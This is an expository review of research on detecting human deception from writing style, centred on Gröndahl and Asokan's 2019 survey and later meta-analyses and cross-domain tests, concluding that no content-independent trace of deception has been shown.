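# Gröndahl and Asokan's survey "Does Deception Leave a Stylistic Trace?"

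## What the survey asks and how it defines deception

Deception detection from text is a field of natural language processing that aims to build programs that can tell whether a writer was trying to mislead. Researchers have built such programs since the early 2000s, and several have reported that theirs classify roughly 70 to 90 percent of texts correctly. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, reviewed this literature to find out what the programs were detecting. If lying itself changes how people write, the same marks should appear in fake hotel reviews, fraudulent e-mails and made-up scientific papers. They concluded that the marks differ between kinds of text.

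The survey appeared in June 2019 in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of review articles. Tommi Gröndahl was then a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland. He was a cognitive scientist with a background in language research who joined N. Asokan's group after a summer internship helping with user studies, according to *Technology that's better at detecting hate speech may also increase security risks*, an Aalto University news item about his dissertation. Asokan specialises in systems security. He spent seventeen years in industrial research, at IBM and then Nokia, and co-founded Aalto's Secure Systems Group before moving to the University of Waterloo in Canada.

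Security researchers had practical reasons to want a lie detector for text. The survey came from a project at Aalto University whose targets include e-mail spam, fake online reviews and fake news. Most research on lying concerned people talking face to face, where an observer can also use physical signs that are missing from an e-mail. A website's operator may have records of who posted what and when, but a detector that needed only the words would work without such records, on text from any source. In several studies that Gröndahl and Asokan cite, non-experts did no better than about chance at telling deceptive from honest writing, and sometimes did worse. People outperformed programs at most other text-sorting tasks of the time, but a working deception detector would have supplied an ability that people lack.

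### The three questions

Gröndahl and Asokan organise their review of writing in English around three questions, which they answer as follows.

1. Does deception leave a stylistic trace that is independent of content? No.
2. Is the deanonymization attack a realistic threat to privacy? Yes, above all when the possible authors are few.
3. Can automatic style obfuscation stop that attack? Not yet reliably.

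A deanonymization attack uses stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to identify an author who wants to stay anonymous. For example, an employer might compare an unsigned complaint with staff e-mails. Style obfuscation, the defence, means rewriting a text so that stylometry fails to identify the author while the meaning stays the same. The programs available in 2019 tended either to leave the author recognisable or to damage the meaning. The two halves of the survey are related because a disguised text also deceives readers, about who wrote it.

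Gröndahl and Asokan answer no to their opening question, but they put it more strongly in some places than in others. In the introduction they write that there is no evidence of a content-independent trace, which leaves open the possibility that one exists but has not been found. In the conclusion they write that they have answered the question negatively. In between, they suggest that recognising an intention to deceive from text alone may be impossible in principle. A comparison of published studies can adequately support the cautious wording in the introduction, but it can hardly establish impossibility, which would need an argument about what deception is.

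### Deception without falsehood

Their definition goes some way towards such an argument. Gröndahl and Asokan start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, on which to communicate is, roughly, to act with the aim of causing certain thoughts in somebody else. Deception is then the case where the speaker takes those thoughts to be false. A person A deceives a person B if there is some proposition P such that:

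- A believes P to be false, and
- A tries to get B to believe P.

Both clauses concern A's mind. P need not be false, and B need not believe it, although in ordinary English we would hesitate to say B was deceived if B had seen through the trick. Other definitions are possible. Even lying has no accepted definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out, and the dictionary's version, a false statement made with intent to deceive, has many problems.

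People can deceive by telling the truth. In the survey's example, Bob asks Alice where Jim is, and Alice truthfully answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. But she also saw him leave, and she expects Bob to infer that Jim may still be there. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025), which also defines deception by the author's beliefs, gives an example in which the deceptive claim is itself true. Someone who does not believe that the Earth revolves around the Sun writes that it does, in order to appear informed. Conversely, a person who passes on a false rumour in good faith deceives nobody. Even a perfect fact-checker would therefore miss both deceptions and wrongly flag the rumour as deceptive.

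If Alice had not seen Jim leave, she would have given Bob the same answer honestly, in the same words. A program that reads only her sentence therefore cannot determine whether she is deceiving him. If deception leaves a trace in text, it can only be a statistical one, a tendency of deceivers to choose some words more often than honest writers do. Whether this tendency exists has to be tested by experiment, because it does not follow from the definition.

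Gröndahl and Asokan call deception explicit when P is part of the literal meaning of what A says or writes. For example, a reviewer who has never been to a hotel deceives explicitly by writing "I stayed here for three nights". Deception is implicit when P is not part of the literal meaning and A counts on B to infer it from the words and from background knowledge that A assumes B has. Alice's answer is implicit deception, and so is a review that only calls a hotel excellent when its author has never been there, because readers assume that reviewers have visited the place. Even if the author sincerely thinks the hotel is excellent, he misleads readers about his own experience.

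To this division they add a rough typology of the deception found in the studies they review. In deception of literal content, which is the explicit kind, the text states something the writer disbelieves. In deception of authority, the writer implies a standing on the matter that he lacks, like the reviewer who never visited. In deception of intention, the writer hides his reason for writing. Their example is the internet troll, who posts to push an agenda or harass somebody and may believe every word of the post.

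The survey puts fake reviews in two different categories. Gröndahl and Asokan list them under authority when they introduce the types, but under intention when they discuss fake reviews at length, because the reviewer's real purpose is to spam the site, whatever he thinks of the product. Both descriptions can be true of one review, but they lead to different expectations. A writer without first-hand knowledge should lack concrete detail, and a program could check for this. A paid reviewer who stayed at the hotel has plenty of detail and conceals only the payment. A collection of "fake reviews" may include both kinds of reviewer, and there is no reason to expect a cue that detects one to detect the other.

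Deception of intention is also hard to fit into the two-clause definition. For a troll who believes what he posts, P has to be something like "I am writing this because I want an honest discussion". That works for a troll who poses as a concerned citizen, but it is hard to name any P for one who openly insults strangers, so some of the trolling research in the survey may not be about deception as the survey defines it.

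### How a classifier learns, and what it may learn instead

Nearly all the detectors in this literature are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into classes. Building one requires texts labelled as deceptive or honest. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) observe in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* that nobody can add these labels after the texts have been collected, because the right label depends on what the author intended. Many researchers therefore ask volunteers to lie, but a volunteer concentrates on producing a deceptive text and may have no real wish to deceive. This is a serious concern under the survey's definition, because if a participant invents a hotel stay on an experimenter's instructions, it is not obvious who B, the person he is trying to convince, would be.

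Next the builder turns each text into a list of numbers, called features. A feature may be how often a given word or pair of words occurs, the share of first-person pronouns, the average sentence length, or the proportion of verbs. A cue is a feature that is said to go with deception. During training, the program searches for the combination of features that best separates the two classes. A simple classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values, and labels the text deceptive if the total passes a threshold. Finally the builder tests the program on texts that were not used in training, since a program that had merely memorised the training texts would score perfectly on them.

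The usual score is accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. It can flatter a useless detector when deception is rare. Gröndahl and Asokan mention an estimate that 8 to 15 percent of the reviews on a typical site are spam. A program that passed every review as honest would then be 85 to 92 percent accurate and would never catch anything. For this reason many studies report precision, the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag, and recall, the share of the texts sought that the program found. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

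F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One troll detector in the survey had a precision of 82 percent and a recall of 75 percent, which gives an F1 score of 78 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a tenth of all texts are deceptive and a program flags everything, its recall is 100 percent but its precision is 10 percent, so its F1 score is 18 percent.

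None of these scores shows what the classifier has learned to detect. For example, a town might have a pizzeria and a sushi bar, with 80 residents who have eaten only at the pizzeria and 20 who have eaten only at the sushi bar. A researcher asks all 100 to write an honest review of the restaurant they know and a fake review of the other. As a result, 80 of the 100 honest reviews are about pizza, and 80 of the 100 fake ones are about sushi. A classifier trained on most of these reviews will associate "crust" with honesty and "wasabi" with lying. It will be right about 80 percent of the time on the reviews held back for testing, even though it has only learned to tell pizza from sushi. In a second town where the numbers are reversed, the same classifier would be right about 20 percent of the time.

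The test on unseen texts did not reveal the problem, because those texts came from the same town. Real collections are seldom so lopsided, but subtler differences between the honest and deceptive halves can have the same effect. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that such accidents of data collection account for much of the success that earlier studies reported. Gröndahl later said in the Aalto University news item that the methods detect only simple features in the data, not lies. He added that complex models pick up such features much as simpler ones do, so a more powerful classifier does not solve the problem.

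### The model of the stylome

Gröndahl and Asokan borrow a question from the study of authorship to separate style from subject. The Human Stylome Hypothesis is the conjecture that each author has a measurable style that persists across texts and subjects. Stylometry, which depends on this hypothesis, infers non-linguistic facts from language, such as the writer's identity, age or gender. Deception detection does the same for deceptiveness. Gröndahl and Asokan therefore ask whether deceptiveness leaves a trace in language, as the hypothesis claims identity does, and whether any of that trace remains when the subject changes. In their view, researchers who study deceptive writing commonly assume that the answer to both questions is yes.

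An experiment in *New Machine Learning Methods Demonstrate the Existence of a Human Stylome* (van Halteren, Baayen and colleagues, 2005) illustrates a proper test. The researchers picked eight students of Dutch whose styles were likely to be similar, and each student wrote on the same nine subjects, including smoking, soccer and Little Red Riding Hood. For every pair of students, a program trained on their texts about eight of the subjects, then decided which of the two had written a text about the ninth. It was right in 493 of 504 trials, compared with about 252 expected from guessing. Because both students had written about every subject, the subject could not reveal the author the way it revealed the liars in the example of the town with two restaurants. The ninth subject was also new to the program, so whatever it had learned must have carried over from the other eight. Gröndahl and Asokan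 still regard the hypothesis as uncertain in general, partly because people change their style from one setting to another.

A content-invariant cue to deception would have to pass the same kind of test, with domains in place of the nine subjects. A domain is a kind of text with its own subject and purpose; *Domain-Independent Deception* (2025), a later cybersecurity study, counts fake news, phishing and job scams as examples. The cue must correlate with deception in the same direction in every domain. If liars avoid the word "I" in one domain and overuse it in another, the word is no use to a detector that has no information about the domain. Even a consistent direction may not be enough if baseline rates differ. Suppose that first-person words make up 9 percent of honest dating profiles and 7 percent of deceptive ones, but 1 percent of honest scientific papers and 0.5 percent of fraudulent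 ones. Liars use fewer of them in both domains, yet a detector that flags any text below 8 percent would flag the honest papers along with the fraudulent ones.

In one respect, a stylistic trace of deception would have to meet a stricter requirement than the stylome does. A program that looks for an author's style has samples by that author, whose habits of language change little from day to day. Deceivers are different people who lie for different reasons, such as to sell a hotel room or to escape blame for a theft, so a trace of deception would have to appear across writers and motives as well as subjects.

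## What the reviewed studies found about deceptive language

Gröndahl and Asokan compared the results of earlier studies to find out whether any cue holds across domains. Their summary tables cover 18 studies of lies and fake reviews by human writers, with material ranging from laboratory games to company e-mails. They listed the cues that appeared at least three times: strong emotion, vagueness, many verbs, words of certainty, and both high and low use of first-person pronouns. They formed four hypotheses from this list.

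- H1: deceptive text is emotional.
- H2: deceptive text uses words of certainty, such as "always" and "never".
- H3: deceptive text lacks detail.
- H4: deceptive text avoids the first person.

Gröndahl and Asokan trace all four to two things deceivers tend to have in common. Deceivers want to persuade, so they may exaggerate their emotion and certainty. They also often lack first-hand knowledge of what they describe, so they may stay vague and avoid mentioning themselves.

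These tendencies can affect the use of the same word in opposite ways. Suppose someone has to praise a hotel he has never visited. "I slept wonderfully" is more convincing than "the beds are comfortable" because it implies that he was there, so the wish to persuade should lead him to write "I" more often. But he would have to invent details about his own stay, and it is easier to write about the hotel in general. The theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger. In the survey's count, five studies found more first-person pronouns in deceptive text and four found fewer. Gröndahl and Asokan chose low use as their hypothesis because writers without first-hand experience should use these pronouns less, although writers trying to persuade should use them more.

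### Lies told on request

Much of the evidence comes from people who lied because a researcher asked them to. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) reports five such studies with 287 students, who produced 568 texts. In three studies, the students argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. In the fifth, half of them took a dollar bill from a book, as instructed, and all of them then told an interrogator they had not taken it.

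The researchers counted words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses a dictionary to sort words into categories such as pronouns, negative emotion and motion. They excluded categories that reflect subject matter, such as religion and death, because they wanted a profile of lying that would work on any topic, which is close to what the survey calls a content-invariant trace.

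An equation fitted to all five studies classified 61 percent of the texts correctly. On the abortion texts its accuracy was 67 percent, compared with 52 percent for human judges. But the equation was tested on the same texts it was fitted to. For a stricter test, the researchers fitted equations to four studies at a time and applied each to the fifth. Accuracy was 59, 59 and 67 percent on the three abortion studies, though each time two of the four studies used for fitting were also about abortion. It was 53 percent on the descriptions of friends and 48 percent on the mock crime, neither better than chance.

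The individual cues help to explain this. Researchers usually report the strength of a cue as an effect size, which is the difference between the average liar and the average truth-teller in standard deviations, a measure of how much texts vary. In the abortion studies, liars used fewer first-person pronouns, by 0.31, 0.85 and 0.75 standard deviations. There was no difference in the descriptions of friends, and in the mock crime study liars used more of these pronouns, by 0.24. The results for negative emotion words were also inconsistent, with liars using more of them in four of the studies but fewer when they described friends.

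Other experiments also produced mixed results. *On lying and being lied to* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) analysed 242 text-chat transcripts and found that liars wrote more and referred to themselves less, which fits H4. But the liars also used more words for seeing and touching. This fits H3 poorly, since someone with no experience to report should have little to say about how it looked or felt.

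The survey describes several more such studies. Mihalcea and Strapparava (2009) collected honest and dishonest opinions on abortion, capital punishment and the writer's best friend through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their best classifier was right 70 percent of the time, and the liars used more words expressing certainty and fewer words about themselves. Lee and colleagues (2009) had 30 people lie and 30 tell the truth in a question-and-answer game, and found that liars said "I" more often. Burgoon and colleagues (2003) got opposite results from two experiments. Liars wrote longer and simpler messages in one, and shorter and more complex messages in the other, but the second set of differences was not statistically significant and may be noise.

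### Lies that nobody requested

People who lie in real life have real motives, but it is harder to know which texts contain their lies. Several researchers studied the e-mails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, although nobody knows which messages were deceptive. Keila and Skillicorn (2005) ranked the e-mails by the cues that Newman and colleagues had proposed and read those at the top. They found some deceptive messages, but also some that were merely inappropriate. Since they had no list of all the deceptive e-mails, they could not tell how many they had missed by using these cues.

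Louwerse and colleagues (2010) divided the Enron e-mails by date into sixteen events, some of which coincided with deception inside the company, rather than judging single messages. They scored how abstract the language was, from concrete verbs such as "hit" to adjectives such as "optimal". The language around the deceptive events was more abstract, as H3 predicts, but it also contained more first-person pronouns, which goes against H4. This is weak evidence about lying, because honest employees were writing e-mails in the same weeks and may also have changed their tone or subject as the company got into trouble.

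Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) studied what executives said about company finances on conference calls. Deceptive chief financial officers used more words expressing certainty, whereas deceptive chief executives used more words expressing hesitation. Negations and extremely negative words were associated with deception only among the chief financial officers. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that the analysis may have picked up the executives' personal styles. Whatever the reason, these conflicting results mean that a cue can fail even within a single domain.

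Toma and Hancock (2012) checked online dating profiles against facts they had gathered about the owners. The deceptive profiles were shorter and had fewer instances of "I". They also had fewer negative emotion words, as one would expect from people trying to seem attractive. Newman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that most of their liars used more of these words.

Hancock and Markowitz (2014) compared fraudulent and genuine papers by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for many publications. The fraudulent papers had more terms for scientific method, more emotional words, more words of certainty and more amplifiers such as "extreme". They had fewer adjectives and fewer softening words such as "somewhat". A model based on these differences classified 71 percent of Stapel's papers correctly. The results support H1 and H2, but only for one man, and the researchers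 advised caution about forensic use because of the error rate and the peculiarities of scientific prose.

### Fake reviews

The highest scores for detecting human deception in the survey come from hotel reviews. Ott and colleagues (2011) collected 400 invented positive reviews from Mechanical Turk workers and compared them with 400 presumably honest ones from TripAdvisor. A classifier that used LIWC categories and pairs of neighbouring words was 89.8 percent accurate, though it may also have learned other differences between the two sources. The invented reviews were less concrete and said more about things outside the hotel. They also contained more uses of "I", more positive emotion words and fewer negative ones.

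Two years later the team repeated the study with negative reviews and reached an F1 score of about 86 percent. The fake reviews had more negative emotion words than the honest ones. The emotional cue had reversed with the slant of the review, even though the task and the kind of writer were the same. The fake positive reviews don't fit some psychologists' view that liars use negative words because lying makes them feel guilty or tense. Ott and colleagues concluded that deceivers exaggerate whatever feeling the text is meant to convey. This is compatible with a version of H1, but one that is much harder to use, since a detector would have to tell exaggerated enthusiasm from real enthusiasm.

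H3 held for some fake reviewers but not others. Li and colleagues (2014) compared fake reviews by crowd workers with those by people with expert knowledge. The crowd workers' reviews were vague, while the experts' were informative and descriptive. One would expect this difference if some fake reviewers lack knowledge and others hide only their purpose. Fake reviews in this study also overused "I", as they did in a smaller comparison of hotel reviews by Yoo and Gretzel (2009).

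### From conflicting cues to no trace

Gröndahl and Asokan argue, roughly, that the most commonly reported cues are linked to deception in some domains and to honesty in others, usually for reasons specific to the domain. A dating profile has to be cheerful, for example, and a hotel review has to sound like the memory of a visit. They infer that the classifiers must succeed because of the content of particular collections, and conclude that deception itself leaves no trace that stays the same across different content.

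First-person pronouns support this argument well, although the survey's count needs a correction. The survey lists Keila and Skillicorn among the four studies that found low use, but they took the cue from Newman and colleagues rather than discovering it in the e-mails. It omits Toma and Hancock, who did find low use. After the correction, five studies still report more first-person pronouns in deceptive text and four report fewer, but the split is not random. Three of the five are about fake reviews, and none of the four are. Jeffrey Hancock co-wrote studies on both sides, which found fewer first-person pronouns in deceptive chats and dating profiles and more in fake hotel reviews, so differences between research groups are a less likely explanation for the conflict.

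The argument for H2 is weaker because only three studies in the survey's list support the certainty cue, though its summary tables show none that oppose it. The finding about hesitant chief executives comes closest to a counterexample.

Counting findings is also a flawed method, because it gives a study of 60 people the same weight as one of 287 and ignores how large each difference was. It leaves out cases where researchers looked for a cue and found nothing. It can't distinguish a cue that really reverses between domains from a weak one whose direction varies by chance. And even if all four hypotheses were false, some other cue or combination of cues might still hold in every domain. The studies therefore support the survey's cautious wording better than its flat negative answer.

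### The objection of Verma and colleagues

*Domain-Independent Deception*, by Rakesh Verma and colleagues, who believe that general cues to deception exist, criticizes the survey's method, most fully in the 2024 preprint. It correctly points out that Gröndahl and Asokan give no review protocol, search strategy, rules for including or excluding studies, or assessment of the studies' quality. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a different selection of studies would have led to a different conclusion.

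Gröndahl and Asokan also argue that the literature comes from too small a group of researchers, since nine authors account for 15 of the 17 papers they count. This figure overstates the overlap, because an author with only one paper still accounts for that paper. Judging by the survey's reference list, Burgoon, Hancock or Ott co-wrote nine of the 18 studies in the summary tables, and the other nine share no author with any study in the tables. The overlap does weaken H1. Of the nine studies that the survey credits with finding strong emotion, Burgoon co-wrote three, and four more are connected through Hancock and Ott. The remaining two are the study by Newman and colleagues and the Enron study that borrowed their cues. But the survey bases its conclusion on disagreement among studies, and researchers who share habits and data should tend to agree with one another.

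The survey covers lies between pairs of people in a laboratory, fake reviews, Enron e-mails, conference calls, dating profiles, Stapel's papers and internet trolls. Its tables include no study of phishing or job scams.

Verma and colleagues add that researchers who study one form of deception at a time are unlikely to come across general cues. Yet a cue that held everywhere would show up in each domain if researchers measured it. They often measured different things, so a cue may be missing from a study's results because nobody looked for it.

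Verma and colleagues' most serious charge is that the survey missed a large meta-analysis, a study that pools the numerical results of earlier studies. The survey's preprint does omit this work, *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015), from its 188 references. In the 2025 journal version of *Domain-Independent Deception*, Verma and colleagues dropped their points about protocol and authorship but kept this one, noting that Hauch's meta-analysis and an older one by DePaulo and colleagues (2003) had both found small markers of deception.

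### What pooling the results shows

Valerie Hauch and her co-authors pooled 44 studies that used software to count words, and estimated effect sizes for 79 cues. The full results are in her dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015). The table gives the results most relevant to the survey's four hypotheses. Some rows exclude outlying studies.

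| Hypothesis | Words counted | Pooled difference in standard deviations | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Emotion words, positive and negative together | 0.11 more in lies | 21 |
| H1 | General negative emotion words | 0.18 more in lies | 24 |
| H2 | Certainty words | No significant difference | 18 |
| H3 | Words for sensing and perceiving | No significant difference | 25 |
| H3 | Words for time | No significant difference | 23 |
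| H4 | "I", "me" and "my" | No significant difference | 22 |
| H4 | All first-person pronouns | 0.14 fewer in lies | 22 |

H2 does badly in Hauch's meta-analysis, although the survey's own tables contain no results against it. For "I", the average hides differences in opposite directions. In single studies, the difference ranged from 1.00 standard deviations more in lies to 0.61 fewer, and Hauch calculated that about 92 percent of the variation between studies was more than chance would produce. Liars used "I" more than truth-tellers did when the topic was neutral (by 0.25) and less when it was unpleasant (by 0.27). They also used it more when nobody was there to respond (by 0.22) and less when they were talking with another person (by 0.34). Hotel reviewers write with nobody there to respond, so the excess of "I" in fake reviews fits this pattern. The meta-analysis that Verma and colleagues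 cite against the survey therefore supports it better on "I" than the survey's own count does.

DePaulo and colleagues pooled twelve estimates of how often people refer to themselves when lying and when telling the truth. The average difference was 0.01, but individual results ranged from 0.91 fewer self-references in lies to 0.86 more. Newman and colleagues thought it was too early to average these results, because some of the twelve studies had counted words such as "I" and others had counted sentences in which the speaker was the main subject.

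The pooled results contradict the survey on "exclusive" words, such as "but", "except" and "without". Newman and colleagues reported that liars use fewer of them, perhaps because it takes extra effort to say what did not happen while inventing what did. Gröndahl and Asokan consider such words too abstract to have much to do with lying, and write that the result does not recur in other studies. But Hauch found that liars used fewer of them by 0.24 standard deviations across 18 studies, after two outliers were removed, and the results varied little between studies. Liars also used fewer in all five of Newman's studies, though the difference was almost nil in the descriptions of friends. The difference also disappeared in the two pooled studies of computer-mediated conversation. Still, exclusive words come closer to a general trace of deception than any of the survey's four hypotheses.

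A difference of this size would be of little use to a detector. If the frequency of exclusive words follows a bell curve of equal width among liars and truth-tellers, and the averages are 0.24 standard deviations apart, the best possible cut-off classifies about 55 percent of texts correctly when half of them are lies, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ten unrelated cues with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations each would together reach about 62 percent, but only if all ten kept their direction in every domain. Verma and colleagues are right that small average differences exist, but such differences can be too small or inconsistent to expose a liar. Hauch likewise concluded from her own results that the answer to whether computer programs are effective lie detectors "must be rather skeptical at this time".

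## Testing detectors on new kinds of deception, and the alternatives to style

Researchers who count cues or compute pooled averages examine each cue separately, so they cannot tell whether a combination of weak cues, or a cue that nobody thought to measure, would expose deception in every domain. A cross-domain test addresses the survey's question more directly. The researcher trains a classifier on one domain, lets it use whatever features help, and tests it on another. If phishing e-mails and fake reviews share a trace of deception, a classifier that has learned the trace from reviews should do better than guessing on e-mails.

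A classifier may fail in a new domain because it relied on the vocabulary of the old one, even if the texts also contained a general trace of deception that it could have learned. It may also succeed for reasons unrelated to deception. If the fake texts in both collections came from crowd workers and the honest ones from websites, a classifier that recognises crowd workers' writing will do well on both.

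In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined 14 English datasets, including reviews, court hearings, opinion statements and messages from strategy games. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on the others. The models generalized poorly, especially across domains.

### Five kinds of online deception

Verma and colleagues looked for general cues in five domains in *Domain-Independent Deception*: product reviews, job scams, phishing e-mails, political statements and fake news. They also changed the definition of deception. Because intentions are hard to establish, they leave them out, and call an action deceptive if the target would be less likely to comply after learning what the actor has kept back:

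P(C | K(A, T)) < P(C | A)

Here A is the action, C is compliance, and K(A, T) is the action accompanied by a full and truthful explanation to the target T of the actor's relevant private information. Their example is microwave pasta labelled "ready in 3½ minutes", which leaves out the time needed to add water. To test whether the label deceives shoppers, a researcher could show the product alone to some and with the explanation to others, then compare how many in each group buy it.

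This makes deception measurable in principle, but the labels in the data come from other sources. The political statements are labelled using PolitiFact, whose fact-checkers judge whether a claim is true, so a politician who sincerely repeats a falsehood counts as a deceiver even though the survey's definition excludes such cases.

Verma and colleagues selected the features that helped a classifier most in each domain. Seventeen were useful in all five: the words "and", "in", "is", "of", "on" and "the", ten grammatical classes such as personal pronouns and adverbs, and a measure of capitalisation. They take this as evidence of shared cues to deception. But their list doesn't show whether each feature was more frequent in deceptive or honest texts. "The" would still be on the list if it were more frequent in phishing e-mails than in honest ones but less frequent in fake news than in real news.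 Very common words also help to separate many other groups of texts, which is why stylometry relies on them.

The cross-domain test is more informative. The researchers trained 100 models on each domain and compared their average F1 score in each of the other four with that of a coin flip. In ten of the twenty combinations, the models beat the coin flip by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. In eight, the p-value was 1.00, meaning the average was clearly below the coin flip's score. The models succeeded in seven of the eight combinations involving job scams, but in only three of the other twelve, all with models trained on fake news.

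Even those three may mean little, because a coin flip is easy to beat on F1. In this collection, 40 percent of the e-mails are phishing, so a coin flip has an F1 score of 44 percent, but a program that flags every e-mail scores 57 percent without having learned anything. In a separate experiment with one model per domain, the fake-news model had an F1 score of 57.5 percent and an accuracy of 41.0 percent on the phishing collection, close to the 57.1 and 40.0 percent from flagging everything. On political statements, the same model was 53.6 percent accurate, less than the 55.8 percent from calling every statement truthful.

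Verma and colleagues single out job scams as a case of good transfer. Models trained on product reviews and on fake news classified 91.5 and 92.6 percent of job listings correctly, with F1 scores above 95 percent. However, the collection contains 13,735 genuine listings and only 608 fraudulent ones, so a program that called every listing genuine would catch no scams but still be 95.8 percent accurate, better than either model. The researchers do not report this comparison. The F1 scores are consistent with the accuracies only if they measure how well the models identify genuine listings, and by that measure the same program would score 97.8 percent, again better than either model.

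One result looks like real transfer. The single model trained on product reviews classified 72.3 percent of the phishing collection correctly, whereas calling every e-mail legitimate would have been correct 60.0 percent of the time. But when the researchers trained 100 models on product reviews with varying settings, the average F1 score on phishing was lower than a coin flip would get.

The researchers find stronger support for universal signals in another experiment, in which they trained 100 models on all five domains at once. Models that did well in one domain tended to do well in the others. A trace shared across the domains could explain this, but so could differences in the training settings, which the researchers chose at random. Models with better settings may have learned five unrelated sets of cues more successfully.

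### Separating belief from fact

A stylistic trace of deception that held in every domain would also appear in new ones. Velutharambath and colleagues collected the DeFaBel texts, in which a lie can be true and an honest statement false. For the first collection, German speakers argued for an assigned statement, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then reported whether they believed it. If they did not, their argument counted as deceptive.

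Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so participants in two later collections, one German and one English, committed to a belief before writing their arguments. Each read five pairs of opposing statements, chose the statement they believed most strongly and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum.

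Someone who believes that camels store water in their humps will write a factually incorrect text when honest and a correct one when lying. Someone who knows that the humps contain fat will do the opposite.

The three collections contain 1,031, 968 and 804 texts, and none of the measured cues correlated significantly with deception in any of them. One of these cues was differentiation, the category in the current version of LIWC nearest to exclusive words such as "but" and "without", which came closest to a general cue in Hauch's meta-analysis. In two older collections of opinions, honest writers used more differentiation words by about 0.2 standard deviations, much as Hauch had found for exclusive words. In the English DeFaBel texts the difference was close to zero, and the margin of error rules out a difference even half as large in that direction. The difference was also close to zero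 in two other English collections, one of statements on any topic and one of people's plans for the coming week.

The researchers then trained classifiers on part of each collection and tested them on topics absent from the training texts. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the cues and of a language model fine-tuned on the labelled texts.

| Collection | Always choosing the commoner label | Simple classifier | Language model |
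|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on five political topics | 50% | 74% | 78% |
| Opinions from the United States and India | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| Statements on any topic | 51% | 58% | 72% |
| Plans for the coming week | 55% | 62% | 70% |
| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| DeFaBel, second German collection | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| DeFaBel, first German collection | 57% | 58% | 57% |

The 57 percent in the last row does not show that the language model can detect deception, because it called every text deceptive. The 78 percent on political opinions is harder to reconcile with the survey. The model had not been trained on the test topic, so whatever it had learned was not tied to one subject. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the result comes from regularities in how that dataset was created. People may also write differently when they defend a political view they reject, but in ways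 specific to this task.

They also tested general-purpose language models without training them further. GPT-4o-mini classified 47 percent of the English DeFaBel test texts correctly, and larger models did not do substantially better. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. In one example, a Mistral model judged four texts about camels, two honest and two deceptive. Some said that the humps store fat and others that they store water, but the model called all four truthful and cited the accuracy of each. A better-informed model would not accept both claims as accurate, but knowing which claim is true would still not show it what each writer believed.

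Gröndahl and Asokan trace the common cues to the writer's effort to persuade and lack of first-hand experience. In DeFaBel, honest and deceptive writers alike are trying to persuade, and hardly any of them can know the inside of a camel's hump from experience. The cues should therefore vanish, and they do. This supports the view that the cues come from the circumstances in which people usually lie. It doesn't settle the matter for lies with serious consequences, such as those told in court, and the DeFaBel researchers warn against extending the result that far.

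### The pooled accuracy of detectors

The overall record of automatic detectors looks much better than this. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research, leaving out work on fake news. It pooled the results of 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent, adjusted to collections that are half deceptive. Newer methods have added little. Language models trained further on deceptive and honest texts were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, were 1.2 points less accurate.

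Much of the evidence also comes from the same few collections. A quarter of the reports used Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, which combine real reviews from TripAdvisor with fakes written by crowd workers. A classifier can do well on them just by telling the two groups of writers apart. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) found that a language model trained on these reviews was 88.1 percent accurate, compared with 74.5 percent for GPT-4o, which saw only a few examples. This gap is consistent with the reviews containing patterns that a program has to learn from the collection itself, although more training usually helps anyway. On transcripts of court hearings, GPT-4o did slightly better than the trained model.

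Loconte and colleagues estimate that a model's accuracy falls by only 4.7 points, from 81.1 to 76.4 percent, when researchers test it on a different dataset rather than on held-back parts of the dataset it was trained on. This finding seems to count most against the survey, because one would expect a far larger drop if detectors had learned only the content of their training texts.

But a different dataset can come from the same domain. Any separate, independent collection counts, so a model could be trained on one set of hotel reviews and tested on another. Some of the tests were probably of this kind, since about 42 percent of the reports study fake reviews, but the meta-analysis does not count them separately. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance between domains, for example when a model trained on deceptive opinions had to detect deceptive intentions. The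 statistical model behind the estimate also has trouble separating the influences on accuracy. For datasets whose labels rest on weak inference, it predicts an accuracy of 12.8 percent, far worse than guessing, and the researchers advise caution about that figure. The small average drop therefore shows that detectors often keep most of their accuracy on a new dataset, but we can't tell from it how many would do so in a new domain.

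Answering that would require many datasets in a common format, labelled by domain. In *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) have since assembled 41 datasets with 387,995 statements, and recorded the topic, type of deception and reliability of the labels for each. They had identified 134 datasets, but could not find 88 of them online and obtained only three of those by request.

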